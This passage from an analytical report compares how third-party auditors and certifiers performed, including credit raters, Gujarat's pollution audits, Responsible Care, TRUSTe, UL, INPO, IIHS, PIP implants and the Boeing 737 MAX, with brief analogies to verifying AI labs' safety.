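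Honest error explains part of this. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the agency's data and assumptions had greatly underestimated how bad things could get. But there are also signs of bias. Griffin and Tang, cited by Bolton and colleagues, found that agencies often adjusted their own models' results, usually upwards. An analyst at one of the agencies wrote in April 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that securities from large issuers, who brought the agencies the most business, later lost more value than those from small issuers. An innocent mistake about house prices would not explain why the ratings favoured the agencies' best customers. Investors had partly suspected this, since during the boom they demanded higher interest on large issuers' securities than on similarly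 rated ones from small issuers.

Some reforms changed the timing of agencies' fees. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main agencies under which issuers would pay up front, regardless of the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the incentive to inflate a rating but leaves issuers free to hide ratings they dislike. A regulator would therefore also have to make agencies publish every rating that an issuer requests. Because guaranteed fees could make agencies lazy, the economists also recommend oversight of their methods. More temptation to inflate remains than the model implies, because an agency that has been paid this year still wants next year's fee.

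Other reforms tried to reduce the importance of ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and gave the SEC more power to supervise the raters. But private investors did not move away from ratings. Baghai and colleagues found that the share of funds whose mandates ignored ratings fell by almost half after 2010. They attribute this partly to a lack of practical alternatives.

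Congress let issuers keep choosing and paying their raters, and they still do. Senator Charles Schumer had compared the payment model to "allowing students to pay for their grades", and Demos, an advocacy group, argued that reform should begin by taking away issuers' power to pick their raters. The Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to structured securities, but the final act asked the SEC to study the idea instead. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that observers continue to argue that, under this model, neither reputational damage nor regulatory penalties deter the agencies.

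The market has not become less concentrated either. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, S&P and Moody's each rate more than 94% of American investment-grade corporate bonds by volume, which is possible because most bonds have more than one rating. The two agencies' dominance gives some protection against ratings shopping, since a large company that sells ordinary bonds can't easily do without either of them.

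### The case for letting issuers pay

The issuer-pays model has survived partly because it makes ratings free to read. If investors had to pay, each would prefer to let somebody else buy the rating and pass it on, and an agency might not earn enough to rate tens of thousands of bonds. Small investors would see fewer ratings than large ones. Regulators, journalists and the issuer's other trading partners also use public ratings, but would not buy a subscription to get them.

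Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because investors who already own a bond lose money if its rating falls. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants biased their ratings in favour of their investor clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might have noticed it.

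Investor-paid ratings are not clearly more accurate than issuer-paid ones. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. S&P's corporate ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large cuts. For ordinary corporate bonds, who pays for the rating seems to matter less than which agency issues it.

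The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends issuer-pays, points out that even in the mortgage market, higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years. The agencies had ranked the securities in roughly the right order. But an investor whose mandate allows only AAA bonds relies on AAA meaning the same level of risk everywhere, and a correct ranking does little to protect that investor if all the ratings are too high.

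Cole and Cooley's theoretical paper *Rating Agencies* argues that reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, the arrangement critics blame. It argues that information is lost mainly because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy. In another theoretical paper, *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue that what a rating measures depends on who pays for it. Investors want to know what a company is worth so that they can trade on it. A company that pays may prefer a rating that also reflects its managers' effort, which rewards them for working harder. If so, the rating that helps investors most may not be the one that most improves conduct.

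The defence is strongest for ordinary corporate bonds, where the agencies have many clients, long default records and published accounts to work from. It is weakest for structured securities, where a few banks brought in most of the work and the products were new. Assessing AI safety is more like rating structured securities than rating corporate bonds.

### A randomised trial of independent auditors in Gujarat

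Environmental regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when firms cannot choose their graders, which financial regulators never did. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay a private firm for a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and waste water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed fresh certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it cost to take the required measurements, so some auditors were evidently inventing them.

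*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the board, that tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in a randomly chosen group of about half, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

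Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without the auditors knowing in advance. The auditors had reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit when they were above it. The clearest signs that auditors had made up readings came from measurements of soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The table shows the share of these readings that fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

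| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Rechecks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Auditors had favoured numbers that passed without looking suspiciously good. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants, though the table shows that auditors still made up some readings. Many auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully about the plants to which the researchers had assigned them. So the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

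Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

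The plants' customers did not read the audits, so reputation can't explain the reduction. Accurate reports worked because they reached a regulator willing to act on them, and they might have changed little if the regulator had ignored them.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and rechecks alone would leave lenient auditors popular with the plants that hire them. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. Rechecking requires something that two people can measure independently, which rules out an overall judgement of an AI lab's safety culture.

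In 2015 the board extended random assignment across the state. Its software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom, and each plant pays a fixed price. The plants no longer choose their auditors, but they still fund the system, as labs would under some proposals for AI verifiers.

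## Studies of voluntary codes and certificates across firms

Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit, but most industry codes and certificates are voluntary. In the models above, a firm can stay out, join and comply, or join without changing its behavior. Several studies have followed hundreds or thousands of firms for years to see which they choose.

### Who joins and what joining changes

Suppose the members of a clean-air scheme cut their emissions by 10% over five years while non-members cut theirs by 4%. The scheme may have caused the difference. But firms that already planned to replace old equipment may have joined because membership required little extra of them, and they would have made the same cuts anyway. The comparison can also understate the scheme's effect. If firms with old, dirty plants join to learn from the others, their emissions may fall slowly even though the scheme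 is helping them.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can see, such as a firm's size or what it makes. They can also compare each firm with itself before and after it joins. This method, called fixed effects, removes any difference between firms that stays constant over time. But it can estimate the effect of joining only from firms that join or leave during the study, and there may be few of them.

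A third method uses an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes firms to join the scheme but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of a chemical company whose New Jersey plant comes under pressure from local regulators. Since the company has to clean up that plant anyway, joining an environmental scheme now costs it less, and all its plants become members. Its Louisiana plant has therefore joined for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant directly. Engineers might copy improvements from one plant to the other, which would make the scheme look more effective than it is, or the company might move dirty production to Louisiana, which would make the scheme look harmful.

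### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in polls most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

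The chemical industry's Responsible Care code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The industry association had never expelled a company for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as persuasion without force.

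King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, and came from a federal inventory in which plants must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Large, well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, as expected of firms with a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join, as were firms in more polluting parts of the industry. The participation model above assumed that a good score is worth the same to every firm. Responsible Care was probably worth more to heavy polluters, because a member that had an accident or faced a lawsuit could cite the code as evidence that it had not been negligent.

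Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the annual fall in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points for the average non-member but by only about two points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have directed outside pressure towards firms that had not joined. When they used fixed effects, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That result is weak evidence either way, because membership grew only from 130 firms to 160 and few firms changed status. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully. The study is therefore better evidence that dirty firms joined than that joining made them worse.

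The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to account for self-selection into membership. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the scheme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. Their earlier working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no effect on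 average and an increase of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis.

A code could increase pollution, probably because membership reduced the pressure from regulators and campaigners, and a firm under less pressure spends less on cleaning up.

The same code appears to have worked much better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be about 15% from the same starting point.

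An explosion can injure a company's workers and stop its production, so managers have their own reasons to follow a code that explains how to prevent one, even if nobody enforces it. Toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The two results therefore fit the distinction between harm to counterparties and harm to outsiders, though neither study tested this explanation.

Adoption varied among 16 medium-sized companies where interviews were held in the mid-1990s. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the interviewers sorted them into four types. "Drifters" did little more than write down what they already did, and "promoters" used the code mainly to improve their image. "Adopters" used it to improve their practices, and "leaders" put substantial money and senior managers' time into it. The first two types fit the definition of symbolic adoption. But nearly all 16 companies involved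 their staff more in community relations, and all demanded more of the distributors who handled their chemicals.

### What changed when outsiders checked

Critics of Responsible Care blamed the lack of outside checks. The association announced compulsory certification by independent auditors in 2002, launched it in 2005, and required every member to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect on the number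 or severity of accidents.

The content of the audits probably explains much of this. An auditor confirmed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but the standard did not say how low emissions had to be. Government rules had also come to cover most of the code. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a draft of the later study, reports that they covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Members also had three years' notice, and any improvements they made before 2005 would have made the change look less effective than it was. The studies show that adding an audit to this code made no measurable difference, but audits can work under other conditions. Those that reduced pollution in Gujarat measured the pollution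 itself and went to a regulator willing to act.

### ISO 14001

The association modelled its new certificate on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 14001 also sets out procedures rather than pollution limits. Certified sites must pass an outside audit but don't have to publish the results.

The best-known study of the standard is favourable. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited power to monitor and punish. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, which covered about 3,700 facilities, found that joining also made facilities more likely to comply with government regulations.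 They treat the standard as a club whose members share a good name that non-members can't use.

Later work is more mixed. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues note that a 2006 study by Michael Toffel also found larger reductions at certified sites, whereas a 2005 study by King and others found a weak negative effect on emissions improvement. Vidovic and colleagues also warn against several early, favourable studies based on surveys. In some of these, the managers surveyed had probably helped decide to seek certification.

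In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu studied American makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment. ISO 14001 certification reduced toxic releases on site at the 10% of facilities that released the most, but not off site. Off-site releases matter because a site can look cleaner by sending its waste elsewhere. In the 2019 published version, the economists suggest that governments encourage large firms to adopt the standard.

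ISO 14001 may look better than the certified form of Responsible Care, despite the similar audits, for two reasons. The first is selection. Firms that seek an ISO certificate often want to manage their waste better, whereas Responsible Care made every member get certified at once, including the reluctant ones. If the favourable studies did not fully correct for this, their estimates of the certificate's effect include some of the effect of the firms' own motivation. The second is pressure from customers. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need ISO 14001 certificates. A supplier that lost its certificate could lose its largest customer, a much heavier penalty than any the chemical association had imposed.

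### Schemes that expel members

A trade association has few ways to punish firms. Competition law generally prevents members from fining or boycotting a rival, and a firm that dislikes the rules can leave. The association can expel a firm, but it then loses that firm's fees.

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association schemes using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to the summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003), at least one scheme tended to attract heavier polluters, while another tended to attract cleaner firms. The schemes that avoided attracting heavy polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

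Lenox presents expulsion as a likely but unproven explanation, because the four schemes are in different industries and may differ in many other ways. The comparison also covers only which firms joined, so it doesn't show whether they improved afterwards. As in the earlier model, a strict scheme can attract clean firms without making any firm cleaner. Some clean firms also avoid weak schemes. Lenox suggests that joining Responsible Care could have damaged the reputation of a small, clean company, because membership would have associated it with dirtier firms.

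Chemical distributors, who store and deliver chemicals that other companies make, ran a stricter scheme than the manufacturers did. According to Nash, their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After it began requiring site visits, it expelled another nine for refusing them. It would not publish the names, so the public could not tell an expelled distributor from one that had never joined.

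The distributors adopted these rules to avoid repeated audits, not because they cared more about the environment. Under Responsible Care, manufacturers had to check how their distributors handled chemicals, so a distributor with several suppliers faced several different audits, and a single common audit was less trouble. For the most hazardous chemicals, a group of 18 manufacturers also paid for inspections of what distributors did in practice, such as how they unloaded trucks. As the distributors' suppliers, the manufacturers had a reason to want accurate reports, and the distributors did not pay the inspectors. Nash found no study of whether the scheme reduced spills or pollution.

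### The TRUSTe privacy seal

When a study finds that bad firms hold more certificates, it can be hard to tell whether they sought certification because they were bad or got worse after getting it. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust a certificate, so Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, asked whether websites displaying a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, were safer than other sites.

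Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. The 2009 conference version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, covers about half a million popular sites and includes a competing seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network.

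| Popular websites | Sites tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A user who saw the TRUSTe seal should therefore have been more suspicious of the site. The seal was still a bad sign when Edelman looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address, so the result was not simply due to certified sites being more complicated and having more ways to fail the tests.

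TRUSTe's certification rules were easy to satisfy. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year, relied largely on their descriptions of their own practices, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from users after January 2003 and decided that none required a site to change anything. One certified company made advertising software known to install itself without consent.

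TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful site first had to change its policies, practices or website. The seal covered how sites used personal data, but did not directly cover the spam and spyware that SiteAdvisor tested for. A site could therefore improve its privacy policy, get the seal and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so the tests measured what mattered to them.

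BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its members did better. Three of its 287 sites failed, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate, but this difference is too small to rule out chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, its members did worse, though that difference was not statistically significant either. Careful checking also kept the programme small. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones. A certifier of leading AI labs would have far fewer applicants, so this problem of scale should matter less.

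The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. In November 2014 it accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked certified companies every year, but the FTC said it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also said that TRUSTe let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle, less than $200 for each missed check. Clients had apparently paid to renew more for the seal itself than for the inspection.

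### Whether a weak scheme can grow stronger

Defenders of voluntary codes reply that few firms would join a scheme that was strict from the start. They say a weak one gets competitors to meet and agree on principles, and its managers can tighten the rules once leaving would be embarrassing. Responsible Care partly followed this path. In 1996 the association gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt all the code's practices. In 2000 it decided to rank members privately on parts of the code, and it later made audits compulsory.

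In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that the association at first resisted the findings of the 2000 study, then responded constructively with outside checks and a system for disciplining members. King sees signs that this helped. One is a 2005 article King co-wrote, which found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. It appeared before members had to complete their first outside audits, so it can't show that the audits worked. Another is research suggesting that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears, but shareholders could have gained even if the plants had become no safer. The later studies of emissions and accidents are better evidence because they compare members with non-members before and after the 2005 change, and they found no improvement.

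A published code gives outsiders a promise they can hold firms to. SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* reports that 21 state legislators asked the American Chemistry Council to expel three manufacturers for conduct they said broke the rules of Responsible Care. The council, which collected fees from these companies, still had to decide whether to act.

TRUSTe's membership got worse as it grew. In January 1998 it had certified 28 sites, none of which failed SiteAdvisor's later tests. By January 2006 it had certified 1,554, of which 3.4% failed. (This share is lower than in the table because it covers all certified sites, not just popular ones.) Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. But it fits the theory that respectable founding members give a seal a good reputation, less respectable firms then pay to share it,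 and the seal stays valuable for a while because users are slow to notice.

Schemes seem to grow stronger when an outsider has both a reason to demand it and the power to punish refusal. The distributors' suppliers could stop doing business with them, and a federal regulator backed the nuclear industry's peer reviews. Responsible Care faced no equally direct threat, and the deadline for its members' first compulsory audits came 18 years after its launch.

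## Case histories of safety certification that worked and that failed

Case histories can show how an auditor came to miss a fault. Studies of thousands of firms rarely show this, although they can show that a certificate changed nothing. Case histories can't prove an average effect, because writers nearly always choose famous successes and disasters over ordinary certificates. Of the six cases that follow, people usually cite three as successes and three as failures.

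### Underwriters Laboratories and the fire insurers

In the 1890s electric wiring was spreading through American buildings, and fire insurers had to pay when it caused fires. William Henry Merrill, who had inspected wiring for insurers in Boston, founded a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). According to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, the insurers' national board paid for the laboratory's fireproof building in 1903.

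When UL issued its first label in 1905, for a fire extinguisher, it added follow-up checks on whether the product still met the standard, because a manufacturer could submit a good sample and then sell something worse. UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* says Merrill apparently got the idea for a label service after seeing how easily people could sell fire equipment that didn't work. By 1923 more than 6 million extinguishers carried the UL mark.

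Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests, so it has the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency. Insurers help to counter this because they would lose money on claims if the label were meaningless, and they can charge more to cover a building full of unlabelled equipment. The mark's popularity doesn't prove that it prevented fires, since TRUSTe's seal also spread for years. Building codes and sprinklers reduced fires over the same period, so UL's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

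### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees wrote the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

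Members' dues fund INPO. Its review teams include staff from other plants, and they read documents and watch operators at work. INPO grades each plant but doesn't make the grades public. Rees describes how INPO revealed them at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangered. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

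Electricity customers had almost no part in this. They couldn't see the grades, and most of them couldn't have switched to another supplier. INPO is therefore evidence that pressure can work among firms that can hurt one another, but it is little evidence of whether customers can discipline firms.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left. According to Rees, INPO needed a regulator in the background with the power to shut plants, which INPO itself lacked.

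INPO still reviews plants and compares them. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains that a plant with three reactors can compare them with each other, while the company's head office can compare its plants with the whole industry. The data range from the performance of single components to a plant's monthly power output. Reviewers record a large enough gap as an "area for improvement".

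American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO's reviews also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

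### Crash tests by car insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has published crash-test ratings since 1995. It can test any car on sale without the manufacturer's consent. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor on each test.

In 2012 IIHS added a test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front hits an obstacle. Brethwaite, Zuby and Nolan (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, report that 13 carmakers had already redesigned models to do better on it. Some reinforced the passenger compartment, and others added structures that push the car sideways, away from the obstacle. The test probably prompted these changes, because a general trend towards safer cars is unlikely to have led so many companies to work on the same corner of the car within about two years.

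The redesigns also seem to save lives on real roads. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. For acceptable-rated cars the reduction was 11%, so most of the benefit came from getting out of the bottom two grades. Because the study measured deaths per crash, cautious people who buy safe cars and seldom crash would not distort the result much, though they may also be more likely to wear a seat belt.

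IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. Insurers gave IIHS $600 million over that period. The estimate assumes that the share of good-rated cars would never have risen without the tests. If carmakers would have made half the improvements anyway, the tests saved about 24,000 lives. That would still be an excellent return, although the $600 million doesn't include what carmakers spent on the redesigns.

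All five tests measure protection for people inside the car, and a stronger roof or passenger compartment does not protect pedestrians. Even inside the car, manufacturers improved mainly what IIHS measured. The Autopian's *A new crash test is kicking automakers butts* reports that front seats became much safer while the tests concentrated on them. A newer test with a dummy in the back seat has forced carmakers to fit better rear belts and sometimes to redesign the rear seats.

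### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about a million silicone breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). European law required a certificate from a notified body, a private assessor that the manufacturer chose and paid. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a gel that the certificate did not cover.

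TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's procedures and documents but never tested an implant. According to a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), PIP made about 20,000 implants of the certified model in 2004, as many as in the previous three years together, yet bought none of the approved gel. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but had not added fake purchases of the approved gel, so the gap that the auditors missed was visible in a department they visited.

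PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The French courts found that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, and that asking the approved gel's supplier would have shown that PIP was using something else. French health inspectors discovered the substitution during a two-day inspection in March 2010. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation, the health ministry advised women to have the implants removed.

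TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) replies that PIP systematically deceived the company and that an assessor with its limited powers could not have detected the fraud. More than 240 German decisions favoured TÜV Rheinland, as did courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland did not have to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless something suggested a problem. French and German courts disagree about whether TÜV Rheinland did its duty. But if an assessor could do everything the law required and still miss the fraud for seven years, the certificate offered patients very little protection.

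The French cases have become expensive. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported an average award of €16,555 to 13 women, and thousands more have sued. TÜV Rheinland's annual report (2026) lists provisions of €472.1 million for the case at the end of 2025, of which the company expects insurers to cover €378.8 million. The remaining €93.3 million is about 39% of one year's operating profit.

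TÜV Rheinland's customers don't seem to have left. According to its press release *Weltweit erfolgreich* (2025), revenue grew 57% from 2014 to 2024 and operating profit nearly doubled. Inflation and acquisitions explain some of this growth, and figures that start in 2014 would miss any fall just after the scandal. Still, Karpoff's distinction between counterparties and outsiders would predict this pattern, because the company's customers are manufacturers and the people injured by the implants were patients, who were outsiders. In 2025 the company gained accreditation to certify management systems for artificial intelligence.

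European rules later made surprise visits to device makers compulsory. In July 2026, TÜV-Verband, the trade association for Germany's testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that a European Commission proposal would largely abolish these visits. Its members earn money from the visits, but PIP's behaviour before announced visits supports its objection.

### The Ali Enterprises factory

On 20 August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, met SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. On 11 September a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows, according to an article archived by News Sniffer.

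Factories normally pay for their own SA8000 audits. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that two inspectors visited and that Social Accountability International, the organisation behind the standard, got much of its funding from corporations. RINA maintains that the factory complied when it was audited, which RINA says was about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. That could be true of the exits, because a manager can unlock a door for an inspector and lock it again afterwards, but it is a less convincing explanation for bars on windows.

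The German retailer KiK was the factory's main buyer. Its *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, and that no fire-safety findings remained after the last audit, in December 2011. These audits were for the customer rather than the factory, but they also failed to prevent the disaster. KiK had a reason to want a supplier with a clean report, but the building posed no danger to its own staff and shoppers.

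The certificate may even have done harm. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* includes the argument that neither the owners nor KiK had a reason to improve a factory that already counted as safe. After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the certificate in their defence.

RINA seems to have faced much milder consequences than TÜV Rheinland. Social Accountability International investigated RINA's audit (3BL Media, 2012). In 2018 victims' representatives filed a complaint against RINA under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, according to The News International's *Baldia factory fire victims movement for safety of workers goes on*. Such a complaint can lead to mediation, but the body that hears it can't order a company to pay damages.

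### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, examine the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

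Some of the inspectors in the Boeing 737 MAX case had seen the danger, unlike the auditors in Karachi. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* summarises an 18-month investigation by the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee. According to Business Jet Traveler, the investigators found that in 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing didn't change the design adequately.

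A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the 737 Max's MCAS software in a simulator, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, and the test pilot called the condition "catastrophic". Boeing did not share the result with the FAA. Good Morning America reports that Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which the House committee saw as a way to avoid closer scrutiny. The FAA's head conceded that certification could improve but denied that the system was broken.

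The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. In January 2021 Boeing agreed with the Justice Department to pay more than $2.5 billion over a charge that it had deceived the FAA, and most of it went to Boeing's airline customers. The FAA has no customers to lose, but Congress tightened the agency's supervision of the manufacturers' employees who are authorized to act on its behalf. An AI lab that relies on its own employees to report dangerous test results to outsiders has the same weakness, since the people who know most depend on the lab for their pay.

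### Comparing the six cases

| | Who bears the harm | Who pays the assessor | Access to the real process | Penalty for refusal | Regulator or insurer behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Users, their neighbours and fire insurers | Insurers at first, later mainly manufacturers | Product tests and follow-up checks | Dearer insurance and lost sales | Fire insurers, later also building codes |
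| INPO | Workers, neighbours and every other operator | Member companies jointly | Deep: reviewers watch operators at work | Pressure from peers, insurer and regulator | The NRC and a mutual insurer |
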